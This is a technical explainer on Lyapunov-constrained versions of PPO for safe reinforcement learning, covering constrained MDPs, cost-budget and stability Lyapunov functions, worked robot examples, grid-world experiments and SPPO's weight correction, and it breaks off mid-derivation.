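# Lyapunov-constrained policy optimisation: how Lyapunov versions of PPO trade reward against constraint violation

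## Background: PPO, safety constraints and Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov-constrained policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. The methods take proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, and add a condition from control theory, the engineering discipline of steering physical systems. The condition uses a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the current state whose change from one step to the next is enough to establish something about the whole future. Some methods use it to keep an accumulated cost, such as time spent over a speed limit, within a fixed budget. Others use it to keep a robot or vehicle from drifting away from where it should be. "Lyapunov-PPO" refers to several algorithms, including SPPO, POLYC and LPPO, and has no standard version.

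### How PPO trains a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, and researchers often test control algorithms on it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, built a version called HalfCheetah-Safe, in which the robot earns reward for running but has a limit on its speed. At each time step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$ (the angles and velocities of the robot's body and joints), picks an action $a_t$ (the torques at the joints) and collects a reward $r_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network with weights $\theta$. The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy:

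$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method for raising this return in rounds. Each round begins by running the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, on the robot for a fixed number of steps and recording every state, action and reward.

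Next comes the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better the action at step $t$ was than the policy's average in that state. A second network, $V(s)$, predicts the return from each state. The error in its prediction over one step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is positive when things went better than the network predicted. PPO adds up the errors from step $t$ to the end of the recorded segment, with shrinking weights:

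$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

(The extra decay factor $\kappa$ usually goes by the letter $\lambda$, but constrained methods need that letter for a price on violations.)

The program then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. To track how far the new policy has moved, it computes the probability ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, which starts at 1. Maximising the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ without restraint tends to wreck the policy, because the advantages describe the old policy and mean less and less as the new one departs from it. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective:

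$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip range $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has left the range $1 \pm \epsilon$ in the direction that improves the objective, but the gradient can still correct a move in the wrong direction. If an action has advantage $+1$, the term stays at 1.2 once the ratio passes 1.2, so raising the action's probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is $-1$, the term stays at $-0.8$ once the ratio falls below 0.8. But if the ratio of that bad action has risen to 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped value, $-1.3$, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

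This safeguard lets PPO take several passes of gradient steps over the same batch before discarding it. The new policy then becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the next round.

The same paper describes a second version of PPO, the one used in the first Lyapunov variant. Instead of clipping, it subtracts a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the old and new policies (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). After each round, the program halves $\beta$ if the policy moved much less than a target amount and doubles it if the policy moved much more. Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty scored 0.74, and using neither scored $-0.39$. These results suggest that the PPO in Chow and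 colleagues' 2019 experiments is somewhat weaker than the clipped PPO that later stability papers build on, and comparisons between the two lines of work should allow for this.

Neither version of PPO addresses safety in the ordinary sense. The clip and the penalty limit how much the policy changes in one round, but not where many small changes may lead. If fast running is rewarded more, PPO trained on reward alone (unconstrained PPO) will drift towards it.

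### A separate signal for harm

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons against subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot speeds. First, no one can work out before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a weight that leads to a safe final policy doesn't ensure that the policies during training are safe, which matters if training happens on a real robot.

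Their preferred alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps harm out of the reward altogether. A CMDP has a second signal, the constraint cost $d(s) \geq 0$, and a budget $d_0$. The problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d(s_t)\right] \leq d_0$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. Let $d(s)$ be 1 whenever the robot is over its speed limit and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that always speeds runs up a total of 100. A budget of 10 then allows speeding for about a tenth of the time, with early steps counting more than late ones.

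The budget applies to an average over runs, so a policy that almost never speeds but occasionally spends a whole run over the limit can satisfy it. The definition also doesn't specify how to reach a good policy while staying within the budget during training. One common approach, PPO-Lagrangian, brings the penalty back but adjusts its weight as training goes on.

Ray and colleagues also address a more basic objection, that someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent even if the algorithm satisfies the constraint. They reply that costs, like rewards, can come from human feedback. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

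### The pendulum and its energy

When a weight hanging from a hinge on a stiff rod is pulled aside and released, each swing is smaller than the last until the weight hangs still. Proving this by solving the equation of motion is awkward because the equation is nonlinear, but we can use energy to prove it without solving the equation.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle from the hanging position, $\omega$ the angular velocity, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length of the rod, $g$ the strength of gravity and $b$ the friction in the hinge. The energy is

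$$E(\varphi, \omega) = \tfrac{1}{2} m l^2 \omega^2 + m g l\,(1 - \cos\varphi)$$

It is zero when the weight hangs at rest and positive in every other state. The equation of motion is $m l^2 \dot\omega = -m g l \sin\varphi - b\omega$. Differentiate $E$ along the motion, substitute, and the gravity terms cancel:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -b\,\omega^2 \leq 0$$

The energy never rises, so the weight can never climb higher than its starting energy allows. Nothing in the argument required knowing the path. (At the top of each swing $\omega$ is zero and the loss stops for an instant. A complete proof that the pendulum comes to rest has to add that gravity immediately pulls it away again, unless someone has balanced it exactly upright.)

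A stability Lyapunov function $L$ generalises this energy. It is zero at the goal state, positive elsewhere, and does not increase along the system's path. If such a function exists, the goal state is stable, meaning that a system that starts close enough stays close. If $L$ strictly decreases everywhere except at the goal, the system also converges to the goal. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) uses this stricter condition. A learning agent without access to the equations of motion can estimate the rate of change of $L$ from two consecutive states as $(L(s') - L(s))/\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between them.

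Control engineers like Lyapunov methods partly because these methods have a weaker goal than optimal control. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces them for cases where any controller guaranteed to do the job would be good enough. Reinforcement learning aims for the controller with the highest return, so a Lyapunov constraint can conflict with that aim.

### Bounding cost and certifying stability

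Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name "Lyapunov function" to something different. Their function bounds the harm still to come. In the discounted form of their 2019 paper, a cost Lyapunov function satisfies

$$d(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[L(s') \mid s\right] \leq L(s) \ \text{ at every state } s, \qquad L(s_0) \leq d_0$$

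The Lyapunov function $L(s)$ is an upper bound on the total discounted safety cost from state $s$ onward. At every state, it must be at least the immediate cost plus the discounted value of $L$ at the next state. If this holds and the value of $L$ at the starting state is within the safety budget, the total discounted cost is also within budget.

Like a Lyapunov function in control theory, this one turns a claim about an entire trajectory into a check on single steps, but it has no goal state and does not measure distance. At a state where $d(s)$ is zero, the inequality even allows the expected value of $L$ at the next state to exceed its current value, by up to about 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

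Stability does not imply staying within a cost budget, or vice versa. The swinging pendulum is stable, but suppose it incurs a cost at every step where the weight moves faster than some limit. With little friction in the hinge, it will exceed that limit on swing after swing and overrun a tight budget. A drone that drifts slowly away from its hovering point in an empty sky is unstable, but it stays within budget indefinitely if only collisions incur a cost.

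Engineers often use "safety" in a third sense. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) defines a system as safe if it never enters an unsafe set of states. This requirement is usually handled with a barrier function, a tool related to the Lyapunov function. A budget $d_0$ on expected cost is a weaker requirement whenever $d_0 > 0$. A stability Lyapunov function can sometimes guarantee that the system avoids unsafe states. Since $L$ never increases, a system that starts where $L \leq c$ stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state if all such states have $L > c$.

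### From hand-built controllers to learned functions

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) was the first work to use Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning. An engineer supplied the Lyapunov function $L$ and a few controllers that were each guaranteed to lower it. The agent learned only when to switch among them, so safety did not depend on what it learned. If every available action lowers $L$ by at least some fixed $\Delta$ until the system reaches the goal, then the system gets there from state $s$ within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps (rounded up), even if the agent picks actions at random.

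Their main test was a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth until it builds up enough energy. Here $L$ is the energy the pendulum still needs to swing upright. Four agents learned the task with decreasing amounts of Lyapunov knowledge, over 25 runs of 20,000 trials each.

| Agent's choices | First 10 test trials reaching the goal | Mean time to goal, last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
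|---|---|---|---|
| Only controllers that always add energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Those controllers plus constant torques | 96.0% | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller, no energy target | 50.4% | 18.7 s | timed out |

The constrained agent was reliable from the start but the slowest at the end. Perkins and Barto attributed its slowness to a specific manoeuvre. When the pendulum is about to reverse direction, the fastest policy pushes against the motion to turn it round sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, so the constraint rules it out. The gap between the first and last rows overstates how much the constraint slowed the agent, because the fourth agent could also apply torque during the final rise, when the other three had to coast. The constrained agent was about 6 to 8% slower than the second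 and third agents. The second row also shows that having the safe controllers available did not prevent failures unless the agent was restricted to them.

All this required someone who knew the physics well enough to write down $L$. The two later branches removed that requirement in different ways.

In the cost-budget branch, Chow and colleagues showed in 2018 how to compute the Lyapunov function from the CMDP itself, given a policy already within budget. Their algorithms assumed a finite set of actions, which suits a grid world but not joint torques. The 2019 paper extended the idea to continuous actions, and its PPO version is called SPPO.

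Chang and Gao's POLYC (2021) brought the stability branch to PPO. It trains a neural network alongside the policy to behave like a stability Lyapunov function, without using the reward or a formula supplied by an engineer. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) changed the learned function so that it can also use data from earlier policies. The PPO version of this method is called LPPO.

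These fit a wider pattern that Kushwaha and Biron find in the field, which has moved decisively since 2017 towards methods that need no model of the system. Constrained PPO also continues to develop without Lyapunov functions. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) revises the Lagrangian approach for robots, and one of its aims is still to stop the constraint cost from oscillating during training.

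### Measuring violations and learning speed

Papers report "violations" in ways that do not convert into one another. Three measures cover most of what they mean.

Violation frequency is the share of policies, sampled at regular checkpoints during training, whose estimated cost $\mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0)$ exceeds the budget $d_0$. Excess cost is the average of $\max(0,\ \mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0) - d_0)$ over the same policies. The two measures can rank algorithms in opposite orders. For example, if one algorithm is over budget by 1 unit at 60% of the checkpoints and another is over by 50 units at 10% of them, the first violates the constraint six times as often, but its excess cost is 0.6 while the second's is 5. Which algorithm is worse depends on the harm the cost represents, such as wear on a gearbox or a crash.

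Ray and colleagues recommend a related measure, the cost rate, which is the total constraint cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It includes every harmful step the agent took, even during exploration, which occasional test runs can miss.

Lyapunov violation, which belongs to the stability branch, measures how much a stability Lyapunov function $L$ fails to decrease. It is the average of $\max(0,\ (L(s') - L(s))/\Delta t)$ over observed steps. It needs more caution than the other two measures because $L$ is itself learned in training. Multiplying $L$ by ten makes its violations ten times larger without changing how the robot moves, so violations are not directly comparable between algorithms that each learn their own $L$. Chang and Gao, and Gill and Constantiescu, plot the states at which the condition fails, which avoids the problem of scale but doesn't show how badly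 it fails there.

"Convergence speed" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of environment steps before return peaks, which is roughly what Gill and Constantiescu mean when they call an algorithm sample efficient. For a constrained method, it can also mean the number of steps before the policy first comes within budget and stays there. An algorithm may be fast by one measure and slow by the other. The second measure means little without the return, because a HalfCheetah that lies on the ground never breaks the speed limit.

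Even when only reward is measured, the choice of metric can change which algorithm performs best. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when they were scored by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when they were scored by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

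## Turning a total cost budget into a condition at every state

A budget of 10 on discounted speeding time applies to a whole run, but a policy chooses one action at a time. Whether the robot can speed in its current state without exceeding the budget depends on how much cost it will accumulate later, which depends on its choices in states it has not yet reached.

The simplest method is to divide the budget by the number of steps and cap each step at its share. Chow and colleagues compared against this method in their 2018 grid-world experiments, where an agent may hit 5 obstacles in a run of up to 200 steps. Each step's share is 5/200 = 0.025, so no step may have more than a 2.5% chance of landing on an obstacle. The cap rules out deliberately crossing even one obstacle, although that would use only a fifth of the budget. The Lyapunov method also limits each state, but it sets the limit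 relative to the cost that a baseline policy, already within budget, would incur from there.

### Why one-step checks are enough

Let $T_\pi$ be the Bellman operator for constraint cost, a standard tool of dynamic programming. It takes any function $L$ of the state and returns the cost of the current step plus the discounted value of $L$ that policy $\pi$ can expect at the next state:

$$T_\pi[L](s) = d(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[L(s') \mid s\right]$$

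In this notation, the cost Lyapunov functions of a baseline policy $\pi_B$ are the non-negative functions $L$ with $T_{\pi_B}[L](s) \leq L(s)$ at every state and $L(s_0) \leq d_0$. If the baseline is within budget, its own expected future cost, $\mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s)$, is one such function. It satisfies the first condition with equality, because expected future cost is the cost now plus the discounted expected future cost from the next state.

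Now fix one such $L$ and consider a different policy $\pi$ with $T_\pi[L](s) \leq L(s)$ at every state. The claim is that $\pi$ is within budget too. The proof needs only the fact that increasing $L$ at some states can never decrease $T_\pi[L]$ anywhere, since the operator averages $L$ with non-negative weights. Applying $T_\pi$ to both sides of the inequality therefore preserves it:

$$T_\pi^2[L](s) \leq T_\pi[L](s) \leq L(s)$$

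Repeat this $k$ times and write out the left-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t d(s_t) + \gamma^k L(s_k) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right] \leq L(s)$$

If $L$ is bounded, the term with $L(s_k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, because $\gamma^k$ does. This leaves $\mathcal{D}_\pi(s) \leq L(s)$, which at the starting state gives $\mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0) \leq L(s_0) \leq d_0$.

Chow and colleagues did this without a discount in 2018. They assume that every run ends within some maximum number of steps, whatever the policy, and set $L$ to zero at the end. The leftover term is then exactly zero after that many applications.

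The new policy has to satisfy the inequality at every state it might reach, including states the baseline never visits. This is easy to enforce when a computer can list all the states, but much harder with a neural network and a continuous state space.

Kushwaha and Biron contrast a budget on average cost with chance-constrained safety, which requires the probability that an entire run stays safe to be at least a set value. The Lyapunov approach can also handle this requirement when it is written as a cost budget. Chow and colleagues do this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered a hazardous region, and assigning a cost of 1 only to the first entry. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability of ever entering the region, so a budget of 0.01 limits that probability to at most 1%.

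### The auxiliary cost

Using $\mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}$ itself as the Lyapunov function is safe but wasteful. It forbids the new policy to spend more than the baseline at any state, even if the baseline has used only a tenth of the budget. To release the rest, Chow and colleagues add a fictitious cost $e(s) \geq 0$ to the real one and let the baseline pay both:

$$L_e(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(d(s_t) + e(s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

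Splitting off the first step gives $L_e(s) = T_{\pi_B}[L_e](s) + e(s)$. The baseline therefore satisfies the inequality with a slack of exactly $e(s)$, all of which a new policy may use.

The condition at the starting state determines how large $e$ can be. If $e$ is the same everywhere, it adds $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$ to the total, so the requirement $L_e(s_0) \leq d_0$ becomes

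$$\mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \leq d_0$$

and the largest permitted value is

$$e = (1-\gamma)\big(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0)\big)$$

The bracket is the part of the budget that the baseline leaves unused. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) explain the formula as tolerating $e$ more cost at every step than the baseline incurs. Over a whole run, these additions total at most the unused budget. In the undiscounted version, the baseline's expected number of steps replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$.

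Substituting this value back into $L_e$ gives

$$L_e(s) = \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s) + \big(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0)\big)$$

So the Lyapunov function is just the baseline's ordinary cost value function, raised by the same constant at every state. This simplifies the condition on the new policy. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the baseline from then on. The inequality $T_\pi[L_e](s) \leq L_e(s)$ then becomes

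$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\big)\,Q_D(s,a) \leq e$$

The constant drops out because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. Sikchi and colleagues point out that an algorithm can therefore use the cost function $Q_D$ instead of a separate Lyapunov function. In practice, this means training one more network like the one that predicts return, but with costs in place of rewards.

### A robot with two speeds

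Suppose a robot is always in the same state and chooses at each step between going slowly (reward 1, cost 0.1) and going fast (reward 2, cost 0.5). Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d_0 = 3$. The cost here depends on the action, but the proof still holds as long as $T_\pi$ averages the cost over the policy's choices.

The baseline always goes slowly. Its total cost is $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, which is 2 below the budget, so $e = 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The Lyapunov function $L$ has the single value $1 + 2 = 3$. For the baseline, the cost of one step plus the discounted value of $L$ is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.8$, which is below 3 by $e$.

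A new policy that goes fast with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $0.1 + 0.4p$ per step. The inequality requires $0.1 + 0.4p + 2.7 \leq 3$, so $p$ can be at most one half.

| Policy | Return | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow (baseline) | 10 | 1 |
| Fast half the time | 15 | 3 |
| Always fast | 20 | 5 |

The update raises return by half and uses the budget exactly. When this policy becomes the next baseline, the auxiliary cost is $e = 0.1 \times (3 - 3) = 0$. The condition is now $0.4(p - 0.5) \leq 0$, and the robot can go no faster. A more cautious first update makes no difference to where the robot ends up. If it had moved only to $p = 0.25$, its cost would be 2 and the next $e$ would be 0.1, which permits an increase of 0.25 and again ends at one half. The allowance shrinks in step with the unspent budget and reaches zero at the limit. (A fixed multiplier behaves quite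 differently here, tipping the robot from always fast to always slow as the price of cost passes 2.5.)

No policy within the budget can achieve a return above 15, so the Lyapunov update finds the best policy for this problem in one round. But the problem is unusually easy because it has only one state, so the budget doesn't have to be divided among states.

### Where the allowance goes

Suppose the robot now alternates between two corridors, A and B, starting with A. The speeds cost the same as before, and going slowly still earns 1. Going fast earns 2 in A and 4 in B, so the sensible policy is to use the budget for going fast in B.

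With a constant $e$ of 0.2, the robot may go fast half the time in each corridor. It does so, because going fast earns more in both, and gets a return of 19.7 at a cost of 3. $e$ is then zero, and the robot is stuck. It would do better to slow down in A and speed up in B, but the condition applies to each corridor separately, so a lower cost in A can't offset extra speed in B during the same update. The robot also won't slow down in A first, because that lowers its return. The best policy within budget always goes fast in B and does so 5% of the time in A, for a return of 24.5 at the same cost.

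Chow and colleagues also consider letting $e$ vary by state. They reason that a larger auxiliary cost permits more policies, which are more likely to include the best one. They therefore maximise the sum of $e(s)$ over all states while keeping $L_e(s_0)$ within budget. This is a linear programme (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints). Its solution puts the entire allowance on the state that the baseline visits least, because each unit of allowance there uses the least budget.

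In the two corridors, discounting makes B count as less visited than A, because each visit to B comes one step after a visit to A. The robot may always go fast in B, but not in A. This works well if going fast brings more reward in B than in A, and badly if it brings more in A.

| How the unspent budget is allocated | Return if speed pays more in B | Return if speed pays more in A |
|---|---|---|
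| Same allowance in both corridors | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| Whole allowance in the less visited corridor | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| Best policy within budget | 24.5 | 25.0 |

Neither rule uses the reward to allocate the budget. The constant allowance is the safer choice because its result depends less on luck, and later PPO methods also use it.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

The 2018 paper proves that, under one assumption, the permitted policies do include an optimal one. The argument begins with an auxiliary cost that would be ideal. For any optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is an $e(s)$, possibly negative at some states, that makes $L_e$ equal to the future cost of $\pi^*$ itself. Computing it requires knowing $\pi^*$, so Chow and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. In the discounted form this is

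$$e^*(s) = \frac{2 D_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\pi^*, \pi_B)(s)$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the amount of probability that one policy would have to move between actions to match the other.

The assumption, as Chow and colleagues restated it in 2019, is that the baseline satisfies

$$\max_s e^*(s) \leq \min\left\{(1-\gamma)\big(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0)\big),\ \ D_{\max}\,\frac{D_{\max} - (1-\gamma)\bar{\mathcal{D}}}{D_{\max} + (1-\gamma)\bar{\mathcal{D}}}\right\}$$

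with $\bar{\mathcal{D}}$ the largest total cost that any policy can run up from any state. If this holds, $L_{e^*}$ starts within budget and permits $\pi^*$. Ordinary dynamic programming, restricted at each state to the permitted choices, then solves the constrained problem.

Checking the assumption requires estimating how far the baseline is from an optimal policy, which the algorithm is meant to find. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

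The assumption is also very restrictive. In the one-state example, a robot that always goes fast incurs the maximum cost at every step, so $(1-\gamma)\bar{\mathcal{D}} = D_{\max} = 0.5$. The fraction is therefore zero, and only a baseline that is already optimal satisfies the assumption. The update from the slow baseline reached the optimum anyway, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

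The term with the unspent budget causes a more general problem, because the assumption can hold only if the optimal policy uses at most half of that budget. Future cost lies between 0 and $D_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving probability $D_{TV}$ between actions changes the expected future cost by at most $D_{TV} \times D_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is half of $e^*$. Adding this up over a run, the optimal policy costs at most $\max_s e^*(s)/\big(2(1-\gamma)\big)$ more than the baseline, and the assumption limits that amount to half the unspent budget.

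The theorem thus covers only problems where the optimal policy leaves at least half as much of the budget unused as the baseline does. When the budget is tight enough for the optimal policy to use all of it, only an optimal policy qualifies as a baseline, and these are the problems for which people impose a budget. Chow and colleagues suggest that repeated updates will bring the baseline close enough to the optimum for the theorem to apply, but this can't happen with a tight budget because the unused budget shrinks as the policy approaches the optimum.

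None of this affects the safety proof, which holds for any baseline within budget and any permitted policy.

### Repeating the update

Chow and colleagues call the full procedure safe policy iteration. Each round computes the current policy's return and constraint cost from every state and uses them to compute the auxiliary cost. It then solves a small linear programme at each state to find the action probabilities that maximise expected return subject to the Lyapunov inequality. The resulting policy becomes the baseline for the next round.

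If the initial policy is within budget, every later one is too. The return never falls, because the baseline policy is always among those the update can choose. With small extra terms to break ties, the sequence of policies also converges, though not necessarily to the best policy, as in the corridor example. A variant called safe value iteration needs less computation because it updates its estimates by one step per round instead of evaluating each policy in full. It also stays within budget and converges, but the return is not guaranteed to rise every round.

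For problems where the agent doesn't know how its actions change the state, the paper gives two learning algorithms, SDPI and SDQN. Both use neural networks to estimate the return, the constraint cost and the number of steps left in the run. They then compute the best permitted action probabilities for a batch of recorded states and train a policy network to reproduce them. The guarantees hold only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

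Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, object that the Lyapunov method must either solve a linear programme every time it evaluates a policy or use heuristics that give up its guarantees. This is less of a problem for the auxiliary cost, since the constant $e$ needs no linear programme. It also keeps the safety guarantee, because $L_e(s_0)$ still equals $d_0$.

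Satija and colleagues instead estimate the cost that the agent has probably accumulated by the time it reaches a state, and require that this plus the expected future cost stay within $d_0$. These conditions are again stricter than the original budget, and Satija and colleagues say that their final policy may be suboptimal. Their safety proof also needs each update to be small. In a run of 200 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step and 4 units of budget remaining, an update may move only 0.005% of the policy's probability at any state. The Lyapunov proof puts no such limit on the size of an update.

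### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25 × 25 grid, where an agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal at a random position on the opposite side. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and reaching the goal adds 1,000. Each move has a 0.05 probability of going to a random neighbouring cell instead of the chosen one. In the standard setting, obstacles fill 30% of the grid and the constraint budget is 5. The agent can pass through obstacles, but each time it does, the constraint cost rises by 1. The results are averages over 20 trials.

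In one set of experiments, the algorithms were given the map and the movement probabilities. Each started from the policy with the lowest possible constraint cost, and obstacle density ranged from 0 to 50%. The equal cap on every step and an older method that replaces the constraint with a more conservative bound both stayed within budget but hardly improved on the initial policy. The Lagrangian method, which penalises constraint cost, earned near-optimal returns in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles increased. Safe policy iteration stayed within budget and performed well at every density. Safe value iteration also stayed within budget, but its return fell behind on crowded grids, which Chow and colleagues attributed to numerical instability.

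Problems of this kind can be solved exactly with one large linear programme, whose unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. On a 60 × 60 grid, this took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (60 rounds of about 25 seconds), and safe value iteration took about 5,000 seconds (200 rounds). The sixfold saving from safe policy iteration is useful, but someone with a complete model and a few hours could compute the optimal policy instead. The Lyapunov method matters more when there is no model, because Chow and colleagues know of no way to extend the exact method to that case.

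The learning experiments tested this harder case. The agent saw either its position or an image of the whole map, and the budget was 1 or 5. The experiments compared SDPI and SDQN with their unconstrained counterparts, DPI and DQN (a widely used algorithm that learns the value of each action), and with Lagrangian versions whose multiplier the researchers had tuned by an extensive search. Training lasted about 20,000 episodes of 100 steps.

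Both Lyapunov algorithms learned to reach the goal within budget, and in some settings their returns were similar to the unconstrained algorithms'. Once they found a policy within budget, all their later policies stayed within it too. The Lagrangian versions often had lower returns and were more likely to exceed the budget, and their results depended heavily on the starting conditions. With a budget of 5 and the agent's position as input, the Lagrangian method did not stay safe throughout training. The paper presents these results as learning curves and gives no violation frequencies, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

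These runs started from a random policy, which Chow and colleagues chose to make the task harder. The theory doesn't cover such a start. If the baseline is over budget, $d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0)$ is negative and so is $e$. The condition then requires a cost reduction at every state, and there may be no policy that achieves it. The experiments suggest that the method can recover from a bad start, but they don't show that it is safe from the first episode.

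A safe baseline is hard to obtain outside simulation. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) lists one as a requirement of the Lyapunov approach. Sikchi and colleagues produced theirs by first training a policy to minimise cost alone, but they warn that on a real robot this training might itself break the constraint. They suggest starting instead from a simple hand-designed controller, which will usually perform poorly but can be safe.

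*Safe Learning in Robotics* mentions one other limitation, the restriction to a discrete set of actions. With continuous joint torques, the sum over actions in the Lyapunov condition becomes an integral, and with continuous states there are infinitely many states at which to check it. An appendix to the 2018 paper sketches how to handle continuous actions by approximating $Q_D$ and its reward counterpart with quadratic functions. The PPO versions instead correct either the network's weights or its proposed actions until they meet an approximate form of the condition.

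## Enforcing the cost condition inside a policy update

In a grid world, a program can change the action probabilities in one cell without changing them in any other, so safe policy iteration solves a separate small problem at each state. But a neural policy uses the same weights $\theta$ for all states, so an adjustment that slows HalfCheetah down in one posture also changes what it does in every other posture.

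In 2019, Chow and colleagues introduced two methods of enforcing the condition, one that corrects the policy's weights and one that corrects its actions. Sikchi and colleagues added a third, Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO), which builds the condition into the training objective. The full safety proof applies to none of the three methods, which all use the constant auxiliary cost $e = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0))$ and a learned estimate of $Q_D$, the expected future constraint cost of an action.

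### Correcting the weights

SPPO starts from the version of PPO that penalises KL divergence. Let $\Delta = \theta - \theta_B$ be the change in weights from the baseline policy. For a small change, the reward part of the objective grows by $g^\top\Delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the average advantage. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero at $\Delta = 0$, so its first non-zero term is quadratic, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$, with $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. The expected constraint cost at state $s$ changes by $c(s)^\top\Delta$, where $c(s)$ is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_D(s,a)]$. The update is then

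$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top\Delta - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s)^\top\Delta \leq e \ \text{ at every state } s$$

No solver can handle a separate constraint for each of infinitely many states, so Chow and colleagues average the condition over states sampled from the baseline's runs. This leaves a single constraint, $\bar{c}^\top\Delta \leq e$. Checking only the worst state would be equivalent to enforcing the condition at every state, but the maximum over states isn't differentiable, and they expected it to make training unstable.

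This problem has a solution in closed form. Without the constraint, the best step is $u = H^{-1}g/\beta$. If $u$ satisfies the averaged condition, SPPO takes it, and the update is ordinary PPO. If not, SPPO subtracts just enough of the cost direction:

$$\Delta = u - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}H^{-1}\bar{c}, \qquad \lambda = \beta\,\frac{\left[\bar{c}^\top u - e\right]_+}{\bar{c}^\top H^{-1}\bar{c}}$$

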